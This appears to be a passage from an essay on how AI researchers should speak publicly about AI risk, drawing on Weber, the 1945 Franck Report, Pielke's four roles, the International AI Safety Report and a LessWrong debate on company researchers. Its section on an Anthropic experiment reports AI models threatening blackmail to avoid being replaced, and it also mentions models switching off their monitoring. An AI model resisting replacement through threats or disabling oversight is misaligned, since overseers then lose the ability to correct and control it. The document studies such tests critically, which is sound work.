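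The reply gives researchers a good reason to answer when someone asks what they would do, because refusing can mislead people as other kinds of silence can. They can say how drastic a response they think the danger warrants and which remedy they favor, and make clear that these are their opinions as citizens. But the reply doesn't establish a duty to campaign. It also rests on a claim about how audiences think, which is another subject outside machine learning.

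### When a warning might backfire

Weber's second lecture, *Politics as a Vocation*, concerns people who do enter politics. He gave it in Munich on January 28, 1919, during a short-lived revolution there, according to Enrique Krauze's *Max Weber’s Lessons for Democracies Under Siege*. Weber contrasted two ways of judging one's own conduct. People who follow an ethic of conviction (also translated as an ethic of "ultimate ends") do what they believe is right and don't hold themselves responsible for the results. People who follow an ethic of responsibility answer for the results they could have foreseen, including those that depend on the faults of others.

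One of Weber's examples was truthfulness. After the First World War, some Germans thought honesty required publishing all official documents, especially those that put the blame on Germany. Weber thought this one-sided publication had inflamed passions and would obscure the truth, and that only a thorough investigation by non-partisans could have done any good.

Suppose the company researcher tells the public that the company's next system could give its owner a decisive military advantage and might also escape human control, hoping that governments will stop the project. A defense minister may notice only the military advantage and order a crash program to build a similar system. By the ethic of conviction, the researcher has told the truth and the minister is to blame for misusing it. By the ethic of responsibility, the researcher could have predicted that some minister would do this and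 must count the crash program among the results of speaking.

That doesn't mean the researcher must stay silent, since silence has foreseeable results too. They might talk to officials before going to reporters, or conclude that the minister would soon have heard of the system anyway.

Weber's ethic of conviction and ethic of responsibility both have dangers. Someone who acts purely on conviction can help cause a catastrophe and feel innocent. Someone who thinks only about results can always find a reason to wait, particularly if they own shares that could lose value after a warning. Researchers are also poor judges of how the public will react, so a prediction that a warning will backfire deserves as much scrutiny as the prediction of catastrophe. A person who cares only about results may also be tempted to put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent when they believe it is 10. Weber admitted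 that good ends sometimes require morally dubious means and that no ethical theory can determine when the ends justify them, but inflating the figure breaks Douglas's rule that values may not take the place of evidence.

Weber refused to choose between an ethic of conviction and an ethic of responsibility. He suspected that nine out of ten people who boasted of their pure convictions were windbags. But he was moved by a mature person who feels responsible for the consequences and at some point still says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." An AI researcher might reach that point when managers ask them to sign a safety assurance they know is false, even if refusing means a less careful colleague will take over the work.

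Max Weber called vanity an occupational disease of academics. He thought it did little harm in scholarship but was dangerous in politics, where vain people are tempted to care more about the impression they make than about the results of their actions. Researchers who move from writing for journals to advocating on television bring this vanity into politics.

### The atomic scientists in June 1945

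James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had publicly resigned his professorship in Germany to protest the Nazis' racial laws, ran the chemistry division of the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. In *James Franck*, von Hippel (2010), a physicist and Franck's grandson, recounts that Franck joined on the condition that, if the United States had a bomb ready before anyone else did, he would be allowed to tell someone at the highest level of government what he thought about using it.

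By 1945 the Chicago scientists had finished most of their work and had time to think about what would follow. On June 1 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on nuclear matters, concluded that the United States should drop the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Within days, Franck was leading a panel of seven Chicago scientists on the social and political implications of nuclear energy. The panel finished its report on June 11.

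In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began by saying they did "not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". But they were among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware", and they felt this gave them a duty to urge the government to act and to suggest solutions.

Their case started from physics. Scientists in other countries already understood the basic facts, so secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years. The Soviet Union probably had enough uranium of its own. A larger American arsenal would not prevent a surprise attack from doing great damage. They thought the country could be protected only by an international agreement to control nuclear weapons, or by scattering its cities and industries.

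The panel then made a political argument, that a surprise attack on Japan would horrify the world and make other countries unwilling to trust the United States in negotiations. It proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States might afterwards use the weapon against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved. The panel added that if international control looked hopeless, even a demonstration might be unwise, because it would start the arms race sooner. The recommendation therefore depended on a judgment about diplomacy, which the scientists could not make from their knowledge of physics.

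Franck went with Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, and Compton's deputy to deliver the report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Stimson was out of town, so they left it for him. Compton argued in an attached note that the report gave too little weight to the lives the bomb might save by ending the war sooner. Military censors later inked out some of the text and replaced a phrase about leaving the decision to "military tacticians alone".

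Compton also sat on a scientific panel that advised the Interim Committee, with Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. The committee asked the panel whether any demonstration would be likely to end the war. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, dated June 16, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) answered that they could propose no such demonstration and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but they recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before it was used. They ended by saying that scientists had "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" that atomic power raised.

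The four scientists advising the Interim Committee disclaimed political competence in the same two pages in which they recommended bombing Japan, though their report is often remembered as the modest reply to Franck's presumption. They had the expertise to predict how bright the explosion would be, but whether seeing it would make Japan's leaders surrender was a question about Japanese politics. Franck's panel had also disclaimed authority on policy, so the two groups disagreed more about what to advise than about whether scientists should advise. The longer Franck Report has one clear advantage as advice, because it sets out each step from the physics to the recommendation, which let Compton name the step he rejected.

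The Interim Committee sided with Oppenheimer's panel on June 21, according to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy. Another member of Franck's panel, Leo Szilard, then circulated a petition to the president among the project's scientists. Szilard (1945) argued in *Szilard Petition, cover letter* that the public's ignorance of the choice increased the scientists' responsibility, because only they could form an opinion about it.

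The physicist Edward Teller declined to support Szilard's petition. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, wrote that the accident of having built the weapon should not give scientists a voice in how the country used it. He thought the people as a whole should decide, and that scientists should press only for an end to secrecy about the main facts. This was close to a case for warning without advocacy, but Teller also suggested that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to inform people. He later told an interviewer, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, that Oppenheimer had talked him out of supporting the petition by saying that scientists had no business meddling in political pressure. Teller said he was ashamed of having agreed. His memory may be unreliable, since the two men had fallen out badly by then. If it is accurate, Oppenheimer discouraged a colleague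 from giving political advice weeks after giving some himself.

The panel's technical forecast proved accurate. Franck and colleagues had expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Their political forecast is harder to assess. According to von Hippel, Stalin gave the Soviet project high priority only after Hiroshima. But von Hippel cites the historian David Holloway, who argues that nothing the United States did could have persuaded Stalin to go without a bomb.

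Franck's panel had an unusually strong claim to be heard on policy because secrecy had kept almost everyone else from studying the problem. Today's AI researchers don't have that kind of claim about the general danger, because diplomats, economists and lawyers can read about it and discuss it. A company researcher who knows of an unpublished test result does, but only until someone is free to publish the result.

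### Whether Weber's rule fits people who post to the public

Weber made his rule for professors whose students could not answer back. People who read a researcher's post can ignore, dispute or ridicule it, and the press is one of the places where Weber told scholars to take their politics. His worry about a captive audience still applies when a professor addresses students, or when a company researcher addresses junior employees who depend on that researcher for promotion.

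But being free to reply doesn't help people much if they can't check what they read. A company researcher who cites a secret test to support a ban has much the same advantage over the public as a lecturer has over a silent class.

Weber could also rely on a change of place to separate the two roles. A professor who walked from the university to a political meeting had visibly stopped acting as a teacher. A company researcher gives technical findings and political opinions from the same account, under the same job title, and newspapers will report both as the views of an insider, so the researcher has to say when they are changing roles. The old boundary works better for the assessor, who acts much like Pielke's science arbiter. The assessor can leave recommendations out of the assessment and make them elsewhere, if the terms of the job allow it.

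The rule fits company employees least well because their work is part of what the public is arguing about. An employee who declines to say whether companies should build more powerful AI, on the ground that this is a question of values, is hardly neutral if they spend the working day helping to build it. Weber wanted scholars to help people account for the ultimate meaning of their own conduct, and employees could begin by giving such an account of their own work.

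Weber's deeper reason applies wherever researchers speak. No experiment can determine how much risk people should accept for the sake of a cure, and a large following doesn't give a researcher authority on that question. Weber thought that an excellent scholar and a political leader need different qualities, and that the people who most often think of themselves as leaders are often the least qualified to lead.

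### Defending claims about society

AI researchers sometimes invoke a boundary like Weber's to avoid answering for what they say. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) examines "social claims" in machine-learning research, which are statements about what a method will do for people or how well it will work in practice. A paper might describe facial recognition as convenient or close to human performance and support this only with scores on a standard set of images. US police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Social claims bring researchers money and influence, but nobody holds the researchers to account when the promised benefits fail to appear.

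Kou and colleagues want researchers to state their social claims openly and defend them with evidence, as they already do for claims about a model's performance. They suggest cataloging common claims with the kinds of evidence that could support each, and drawing diagrams that link a claim to its evidence. The standard seems achievable, since a conference on deployed applications of AI has for decades published papers with evidence more varied than test scores.

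One objection is that scientists have no training in social and political matters, which is close to what Oppenheimer's panel said in 1945. Kou and colleagues answer that there is a middle ground between doing everything and doing nothing, and that they aren't asking anyone to become a social scientist. They also reject the suggestion that researchers should just delete such promises from their papers, because reviewers and funders would still read them into the work. They reply to those who fear for free inquiry that outside pressure can improve science. In the 1980s, AIDS activists objected to clinical trials that used unrealistically uniform groups of patients, and researchers developed a second valid way to run trials, closer to ordinary medical practice.

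Their argument is compatible with Weber's. He wanted scholars to keep their values out of their lectures, but he did not excuse them from defending their factual claims. "This system will help doctors detect cancer earlier" is a claim about society, but it is also a factual claim that evidence can support or refute.

Kou and colleagues write mostly about promised benefits, but their reasoning extends to warnings. A professor who tells a funding agency that AI will transform medicine can't then tell a reporter that its dangers to society are outside the field. Someone who says that AI may kill everyone also owes the public the grounds for that claim, even though nobody can test it as they could test a medical tool in hospitals. Their idea is still only a proposal, and they leave it to others to trace how a particular claim leads to a particular harm.

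Campaigners for a ban make social claims as well. A machine-learning researcher who says that governments could enforce a ban should be able to support that claim, and could write the proposal with someone who has studied how countries verify treaties. If that person concludes that inspectors would miss most hidden data centers, the researcher should change the proposal, but shouldn't lower their estimate of the danger just because their preferred remedy wouldn't work.

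## Which public role should the researcher take?

A researcher who knows which parts of an argument rest on their expertise still has to decide which parts to present to the public. They could publish and say no more, answer officials' questions, campaign for a ban, or lay out several policies and let others choose. Roger Pielke's book *The Honest Broker* (2007) is the best-known guide to this decision.

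### Pielke's four roles

In the opening chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, Pielke imagines a visitor asking a local resident where to eat. A pure scientist hands over the government's dietary guidelines. A science arbiter answers whatever the visitor asks, like a hotel concierge. An issue advocate steers the visitor to a favorite restaurant, and an honest broker provides information on all the restaurants in town.

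Pielke calls these ideal types, which real people only approximate. He doubts that pure scientists exist at all, a view he expressed jokingly in a University of Colorado podcast (2023). The word "honest" misleads some readers, since an issue advocate can also be truthful. Pielke explains that honest brokers are defined by their commitment to clarifying or widening the choices.

The roles come from two assumptions that experts make, often without noticing. One is about how democracy works. In the view Pielke names after US president James Madison, interest groups compete, and experts lend their knowledge to the side they favor. In the view he takes from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, the public can't work out policies itself, so experts and leaders should offer it alternatives to choose from.

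The other assumption is about how science feeds into decisions. According to the "linear model", scientists establish the facts first, and the facts then guide policy or even compel it. According to the "stakeholder model", the people who will use the knowledge should influence what scientists study, and nobody should regard the results as free of values. Each role combines a view of democracy with a view of science:

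| | Linear model of science | Stakeholder model of science |
|---|---|---|
| **Interest groups compete (Madison)** | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| **Experts set out choices (Schattschneider)** | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

A pure scientist can therefore stay out of politics with a clear conscience, trusting that some interest group will find and use the published facts.

### Tornadoes and abortion

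Pielke's procedure for choosing a role starts with the decision people face. If they share a goal and the facts are fairly certain, the researcher should be a science arbiter when the work bears on the decision and a pure scientist when it doesn't. If people's values conflict or the uncertainty is high, facts alone won't settle the decision. The researcher must then choose whether to narrow the options, as an issue advocate, or to clarify and widen them, as an honest broker.

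He illustrates this with a thought experiment in the chapter *Values*. Fifty people are in an auditorium when someone says that a tornado is approaching, and they must decide whether to shelter in the basement. They all want to live, so they need to know where the tornado is and how fast it is moving. If the same fifty people had to decide whether their community should permit abortion, no measurement would bring them to agree.

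The economist David Pannell (2007), in *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, reproduces Pielke's list of contrasts between the two. In tornado politics, people use information to compare their options and want complete analysis. In abortion politics, they use information to justify what they have already decided and want selective analysis. Pielke regards neither kind as better. Problems arise when scientists mistake one for the other, as Pannell thinks they have done with climate change.

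AI risk resembles a tornado in that nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, but the comparison has to include disagreement about the odds and the harm that precautions can do. Suppose one forecaster in the auditorium puts the chance of a tornado at 10 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. Suppose also that surgeons are operating upstairs, and that moving everyone to the basement would kill the patient. The patient's family and the other people in the building could then disagree about what to do even if they trusted the same forecaster.

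AI risk as a whole meets neither of Pielke's conditions, because the uncertainty is high and people disagree about how much present benefit they would give up for safety. A researcher who speaks about the whole problem therefore has to choose between issue advocacy and honest brokering.

Many smaller questions within the problem are still like the tornado. People on every side could accept the same answer to whether a particular model switches off its monitoring, or whether inspectors could detect a data center from its electricity use. A researcher can serve as a science arbiter on these questions. It would be a mistake to treat them as contests of values, for instance by dismissing a worrying test because the tester favors a ban.

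The boundary can also move. In *Speaking Honestly to Power*, a review of Pielke's book for American Scientist, Sheila Jasanoff (2008) argues that new knowledge often turns disputes about values into questions that facts constrain. She suggests that people once saw driving a large car as a lifestyle choice, but knowledge about the climate has made it look harmful. If researchers found a testable mechanism for AI catastrophe, as Rowland and Molina did for ozone depletion, AI risk would become more like a tornado. People would still disagree about how much to give up for safety, though this would matter less if the danger proved to be near and certain.

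### Stealth issue advocacy

Pielke's fifth category is for people who hide advocacy behind one of the other roles. In *Stealth Issue Advocacy*, Pielke (2010) defines this as scientists claiming to focus on science while seeking to advance a political agenda. Elsewhere, Pielke describes it as trying to "swim in a sea of politics without getting wet".

An AI researcher would be a stealth advocate if they told a parliamentary committee, "I take no position on policy, but the evidence leaves no alternative to a ban." They would be presenting judgments about enforcement, rival countries and acceptable risk as if they were findings.

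Pielke thinks this harms science because people come to see scientific advice as just more politics and lose sight of what it can offer. This could happen with AI. If people say a ban follows from a 10 percent estimate, anyone who opposes the ban has a reason to attack the estimate. Researchers who produced it carefully, and who may not want a ban, then have to defend it against people who would otherwise not have cared about it.

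Stealth advocacy harms policy because people argue about whose experts are right instead of what to do. It can also convince officials that the evidence leaves only one choice, so they have no reason to look for a better one. Taylor Dotson (2022), in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, points out that when experts' claims are what's in dispute, political groups compete for the authority to speak for the science, and whoever gets it can discourage dissent. His example is the Iraq War, when selective use of intelligence made an invasion look like the only realistic option.

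Stealth advocacy is hard to prove because it depends on a person's intentions. Pielke's main example shows the difficulty. In 2001 the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg published *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, which argued that many environmental problems were less serious than people believed. Several prominent scientists attacked the book, including John Holdren, who said that exposing its errors was "not a political act but a scientific duty". In the Cato Institute's *When scientists politicize science*, Pielke objected that the critics were treating scientific arguments as political ones, and so reinforcing a misleading idea of how science supports policy.

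Ken Rice (2021), in *Some reflections on (corona) truth wars*, replies that the critics had good reason to complain about the science, citing a later review of the controversy that concluded the book was not a reliable source of information. Rice argues that, on Pielke's account, people who correct bad scholarship are stealth advocates if they keep quiet about their politics and issue advocates if they don't. Either way, someone can accuse them of politicizing science, which makes it harder for the public to learn which information is reliable.

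Rice is right that a political motive doesn't turn a correction into stealth advocacy. A professor who wants a ban may still correct an executive who exaggerates how well a safety method works. It becomes stealth advocacy only when the professor presents the ban as part of the correction, for instance by saying that because the method fails, science requires companies to stop.

### Objections to the scheme

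Pielke clearly hopes that more scientists will become honest brokers, but few people could do the job alone. In *Finding the balance between science and values in public engagement*, the climate scientist Simon Donner asks how anyone could fully explain the research on storm damage in 700 words for a newspaper. Choosing which findings to present to the public takes subjective judgment, which an honest broker is supposed to avoid. Following a suggestion by Stephen Schneider, Donner recommends publishing the detailed evidence separately, but admits this only partly solves the problem.

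Pielke largely agrees. He writes that committees are the best honest brokers and science arbiters, because individuals have biases and nobody knows everything relevant to a policy. He also thinks these committees should have official standing and good connections to policymakers. Most individual researchers therefore can't be full honest brokers. A machine-learning professor who tried to list every reasonable policy on AI would need to know about treaties, insurance, competition law and the chip industry.

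A committee's choice of options is still political. Rice quotes the political theorist Mark Brown, who wrote that every definition of policy options "involves the exercise of power", even when an honest broker provides it. Suppose a committee tells ministers that they could ban advanced AI, license it or rely on voluntary promises, but leaves out public ownership and a government program to build such systems faster. The ministers may never consider either.

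Jasanoff adds that narrowing the choices sometimes serves the public better. In 1984 a British committee on embryo research proposed letting scientists experiment on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilization. People with very different views of the embryo could accept that limit. A longer list of options might have prolonged the dispute.

Pielke's favorite model of an honest broker is a travel website, which lists places people could go without recommending one. This answer is weaker than he supposes, because the website's operators choose which flights appear first. His better answer is that a country doesn't always need honest brokers. If advocacy groups together cover the reasonable choices, the public can compare their proposals. Committees are most useful when the debate is stuck on two or three options and someone needs to find another. Pielke argues that when science academies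 campaign for one side, they miss the chance to suggest a policy that could break the deadlock, as substitutes for CFCs did in the ozone debate and tradable pollution permits did in the acid rain debate.

Another objection is that the scheme suits slow problems better than emergencies. Dotson writes that honest brokering can look "feckless" while politicians argue and do nothing. Brokering can also be slow. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. By the end of 2026, the best agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A committee that reports once a year will describe systems that companies have already replaced.

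Pielke argues that the right role depends on the situation. In his example, a tornado is approaching an auditorium, and the people inside need an arbiter who can quickly tell them where it is rather than an expert who lists their options at length. This works when everyone agrees that there is an emergency, but people disagree about whether AI is one. His scheme still allows researchers who are convinced of the danger to act. Pielke says issue advocates have "a noble role in any democracy", and a researcher may take up that role without waiting for a committee, as long as they are open about it.

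Dotson prefers the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", who openly takes a side but uses their expertise to find steps that opponents could accept. Dotson's best example is an institute in Massachusetts whose scientists help companies find affordable substitutes for toxic chemicals, without first having to prove how dangerous each chemical is. Similarly, an AI researcher who wants a ban could help companies design a system for reporting dangerous incidents, which many opponents of a ban would support. Dotson concedes that this approach usually brings small improvements. People who expect a catastrophe within ten years may think this is too slow, but a modest rule that passes will reduce the danger more than an unsuccessful campaign for a ban.

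### The International AI Safety Report

The clearest example of science arbitration in AI is the *International AI Safety Report*. World leaders asked for it at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and the second and latest in February 2026.

Bengio and colleagues describe a process designed to keep the writing independent of the governments that wanted the report. A team of more than 30 people had full discretion over the text. Specialists reviewed early drafts, and a combined draft then received comments from the governments' nominees, senior researchers, civil society groups, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers used comments where they thought it appropriate and made no specific policy recommendations.

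The chapters on what AI can do and how it might cause harm answer factual questions for decision makers, as a science arbiter should. The chapter on managing risk is closer to honest brokering. It covers companies' safety practices, technical safeguards, models that anyone can download, and ways to make society more resilient. A minister could use it to compare measures, but it doesn't recommend which to adopt.

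Brown's point about power applies here too. After consultation, the team limited the second edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. It dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered. Someone who thinks that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms could fairly call this a political choice. But the team made the choice openly, announcing the change and referring readers to the United Nations' scientific panel for the broader issues.

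That panel's preliminary report, released on July 1, 2026, covers human rights, the economy, culture and child safety as well as security. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's co-chairs spoke more bluntly in the press release. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grew. The journalist Maria Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". A science arbiter could make Bengio's remark. Ressa's is a political judgment about companies and markets, though not a policy recommendation.

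Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and is openly an issue advocate. On September 23, 2026, he told the UN Security Council that governments should license the most advanced AI and require its developers to carry liability insurance. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* also calls for developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it, and again before they release it.

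Bengio made the recommendations in his own name and left them out of the assessment, so this isn't stealth advocacy. Governments also knew his views when they chose him, since he had publicly signed a call for a pause in AI development months before the Bletchley summit. Still, a government that dislikes licensing now has an excuse to dismiss the assessment as the work of a campaigner. The disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent the chair's views offers limited protection, because the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. An ordinary contributor, one of more than 100, could make the same speech with much less damage to the assessment's reputation.

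### The extinction statement and the campaign for a halt

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement's signatories were issue advocates by Pielke's standard, which counts support for a general direction as advocacy, along with support for a law or a candidate. The statement names no policy, but it goes beyond a warning by saying what governments "should" treat as important. It also gives neither the probability nor the evidence that a useful warning needs. The signatories narrowed the choices very little, since someone who wanted a ban could sign, and so could someone who wanted public money for safety research.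 They weren't stealth advocates, because readers could not mistake a sentence about global priorities for a scientific result.

Because the statement was vague, people who disagreed about policy could sign it to show a shared concern, but readers had to guess what each signatory wanted. A researcher who signs such a statement should therefore be ready to say what they would do about the danger.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, openly urges governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the development of AI that surpasses humans. MIRI was known for technical research on controlling advanced AI until it decided in 2024 to put public communication and policy first. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, then argued for the halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

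This is pure issue advocacy, and MIRI is open in its publications about the policy it supports. That openness makes it easier for critics to accept MIRI's technical arguments and reject the halt, or the reverse. In 2025 two MIRI researchers compared four courses that governments might take, including a national AI project in the United States and light regulation, and said they favored building the means to halt development. They weren't acting as honest brokers, because they wanted readers to choose that option.

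### An experiment built to persuade

Experiments are harder to assign to one role when researchers design them partly to impress policymakers. In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which AI models worked as assistants at an invented company. The model learned that someone planned to replace it and found information it could use to threaten that person. Models from several developers often made the threat. Newspapers around the world reported that AI would resort to blackmail to save itself.

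A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later told Gideon Lewis-Kraus of *The New Yorker* that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the danger. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the remark on his blog that March.

This remark invites the charge of stealth advocacy. Anthropic presented the test as research, and officials who heard about it probably assumed that the researchers wanted to learn how models behave. If the researchers wanted to alarm officials instead, they had a reason to choose the most dramatic scenario over the most informative one, and a dull result would have been useless to them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team tries 50 scenarios and publishes only the one in which a model makes threats 80 percent of the time. The figure would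 be accurate but would badly mislead officials about how models usually behave. The remark doesn't show that Anthropic selected its results this way, but it does show why readers need to know how many scenarios a team tried.

Defenders of the exercise can point out that a demonstration may be both vivid and true. Fire departments burn furnished rooms to show how quickly a fire spreads. They choose the furniture and light the match, but the fire is real, and people who watch it learn something they wouldn't learn from a table of burn rates. Anthropic also said that the scenario was artificial and that it knew of no such case in real use, and it released its methods so that others could repeat the test. Making officials notice a danger is also different from telling them what to do about it, and the remark describes an attempt to warn, without mentioning any law that the team wanted.

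That last point is the best defense, and it means the remark alone doesn't prove stealth issue advocacy. Pielke's definition requires a hidden political agenda, and wanting officials to take a risk seriously is compatible with many policies. The charge would be stronger if Anthropic used the result to lobby for a particular law while describing the test as neutral science. Lewis-Kraus's source was also one member of a team, and the other members may have had different reasons for running the test.

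The defense still leaves open what the experiment shows. James Franck's panel also wanted a demonstration to influence governments, and a bomb that exploded in a desert would have exploded much the same way over a city. But nobody knows whether a model that makes threats in an invented office would make them in a real one. The model may have recognized the story as a test, or followed the plot the designers seemed to have written for it. The result shows that models can behave this way under pressure, but not how often they will.

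Researchers who build such demonstrations should say in the original publication that they chose the scenario partly to get attention. They should also report how many other scenarios they tried and what happened in them. Officials could then be as alarmed as the evidence warrants. Researchers shouldn't use a demonstration that impresses people only when they don't know its purpose.

### Roles for the three researchers

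The professor has the widest choice of roles. They can serve as a science arbiter when a legislator asks how well safety tests work, and as an issue advocate when they write a newspaper article in favor of a ban. If they do both in the same answer, they must say which parts are fact and which are advocacy. They still have to choose a role if they call themselves a "science communicator", and Pielke warns that people who use that label without thinking about their role easily become stealth advocates. If the professor wants to be an honest broker, they should write with colleagues in law, economics and diplomacy.

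The company researcher can be a science arbiter about their own tests if outsiders can check the results. They can hardly be an honest broker on whether governments should slow AI companies down. In *Devaluing Science*, Jonathan Adler (2007) describes an honest broker as someone with no stake in the outcome, but the company researcher's salary and shares give them one. Even a complete and fair list of options would look suspicious coming from them. If they want to influence policy, open advocacy is more credible because listeners know to discount it.

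Inside the assessment, the assessor should be a science arbiter and help the committee broker options if its terms allow. Outside it, the assessor may advocate as Bengio does, but should weigh the effect on colleagues whose work depends on governments' trust. The more closely the public identifies an assessor with the assessment, the stronger the case for leaving advocacy to others until the assessment is finished.

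### Telling the roles apart

A researcher's answer to a direct question, such as whether governments should ban the training of more capable AI, can show which role they have taken. A pure scientist will refer the questioner to published papers. A science arbiter will explain what is known about the dangers and about detecting secret training, and will leave the decision to others. An honest broker will compare a ban with licensing, compulsory testing and no new rules, including the advantages of options the broker dislikes. An issue advocate will say yes and explain why. A stealth advocate will say it isn't a political question, because the science has already answered it.

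Who chose the question also helps show which role a researcher is playing. Arbiters mostly answer questions from decision makers, while advocates raise the subjects they want people to discuss. If a researcher claims only to report results, but every result they publicize supports the same law, readers should ask what else the researcher found.

Scientists are entitled to private opinions, and one who keeps them out of an assessment isn't a stealth advocate. Stealth advocacy shows more clearly in how a researcher responds to someone who accepts all of their findings but still opposes the policy they favor. An open advocate will argue about costs, enforcement or values, while a stealth advocate will accuse the person of not understanding the science.

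## Should an AI company's researcher speak publicly or press from inside?

Open advocacy costs a tenured professor little, but a researcher at an AI company may lose influence over the people who build the systems. Many such researchers therefore keep their opinions about the industry inside the company. Ishual and Bagiński (2025), in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, argued that some of them ought to stop doing so. Their essay appeared on LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers, and employees of several AI companies replied beneath it. (Ishual is the pen name of Samuel Buteau.)

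### What the essay asks for

Ishual and Bagiński's argument is narrower than their title. It addresses people who joined an AI company to make AI safer, who think the race between companies is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment, and who would prefer a ban to the present course. They argue that these people should say so publicly. The ban would cover artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), or whatever kind of AI the employee expects to cause extinction, and would last at least until someone knows how to build such AI safely. Employees who think a ban would do more harm than good have no obligation to call for one.

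The essay doesn't ask anyone to resign. It says employees can call an international agreement plan A and treat their own work, which may make the race slightly less dangerous, as plan B. It compares this to the Cold War, when the United States was willing to build more warheads but made clear that it would accept mutual reductions.

Ishual and Bagiński also want influential employees to press the company to promise not to retaliate against people who make such statements, and to say publicly if they can't get that promise. They think other people who worry about AI should praise employees who speak out and be deeply skeptical of the motives of those who join a company and stay silent.

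One of their reasons comes from the stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 4 to a hunter, a rabbit is worth 1, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Going for the stag then makes sense only if the chance that the other hunter will do the same is above 25 percent. Two hunters who would both prefer the stag may settle for rabbits because neither has told the other so. Similarly, employees of rival companies who would all welcome an enforced stop may keep racing because none of them knows how many others agree.

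Their other reason is that working at a company can lead people to defend work they would once have refused. Each compromise can look sensible at the time, since someone worse might replace anyone who leaves. The essay suggests that employees ask in advance how surprised they would be to find, some years later, that they had gone along with the company and stopped pressing for change.

### Nanda and Soares

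Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, made the most detailed case against the essay. He doubted that governments would agree to a ban or carry it out competently, so he would rather use any public advocacy to support policies with a better chance. He expected that one more statement from an employee would go unnoticed, or would annoy people in the company and reduce the employee's influence. He worried most that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers. He wasn't much worried about dismissal, since a company that fired someone for this would risk creating a martyr. Nanda isn't quite the person the essay addresses, because he doesn't think controlling advanced AI is so hard that every other plan is doomed.

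Nanda described permission to talk to the media as a repeated game. A large company lets employees give interviews as long as its communications staff trust them not to produce an alarming headline, and an employee who breaks that trust loses later opportunities to speak. Even a single outburst may never reach the public, because companies often demand the right to edit a podcast and its hosts want to keep interviewing other employees. Nanda thought giving interviews against instructions was much more serious than writing a blunt post on social media.

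Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, replied that many policymakers are unsure whether the race to superintelligence is real and whether it is dangerous, and that they look to the companies for signals. If insiders admit to "lots of risk" without adding that they would rather everyone stopped, including their own employer, policymakers notice the omission. Soares said he had heard this kind of response from several elected officials.

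He also argued that safety researchers lend the race legitimacy, because companies justify dangerous work partly by pointing to the people they employ to make it safe. He thought officials would be much more likely to take notice if those people all resigned and called the race reckless. Nanda doubted this too, because much of the ordinary work of getting models to do what users want could pass for safety research, and most of the people who do it wouldn't leave.

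Soares wanted researchers who discuss technical work on a podcast to mention, in a friendly aside, that the whole situation is crazy and that stopping would be better, but he didn't expect every researcher to become a campaigner. He agreed with Nanda that a little-known researcher would probably do more good by trying earnestly and courageously to change opinion inside the company. Nanda was more optimistic about internal memos and frank comments in company-wide channels than about public statements. They still disagreed about how much a researcher can achieve inside, whether one more public voice matters, and whether silence misleads.

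### What inside influence is worth

Nanda pointed out that a large company is a bureaucracy whose parts often act independently. Strict interview rules are weak evidence of whether engineers will adopt a safer training method, or whether executives will listen to a safety researcher in a crisis. He believes his own work at Google DeepMind is good for the world. Outsiders can hardly check this, because an employee who talks an executive out of something usually does it in private.

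Failures of pressure from inside are easier to see. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, said when he left that the company had put new products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Few safety researchers have held a stronger position inside a company. But this was only one company, and a success of the kind Nanda has in mind might never become public.

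Pressing from inside also carries risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the same team, said that OpenAI gave him a warning after he sent its board a memo about weak security, and later fired him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

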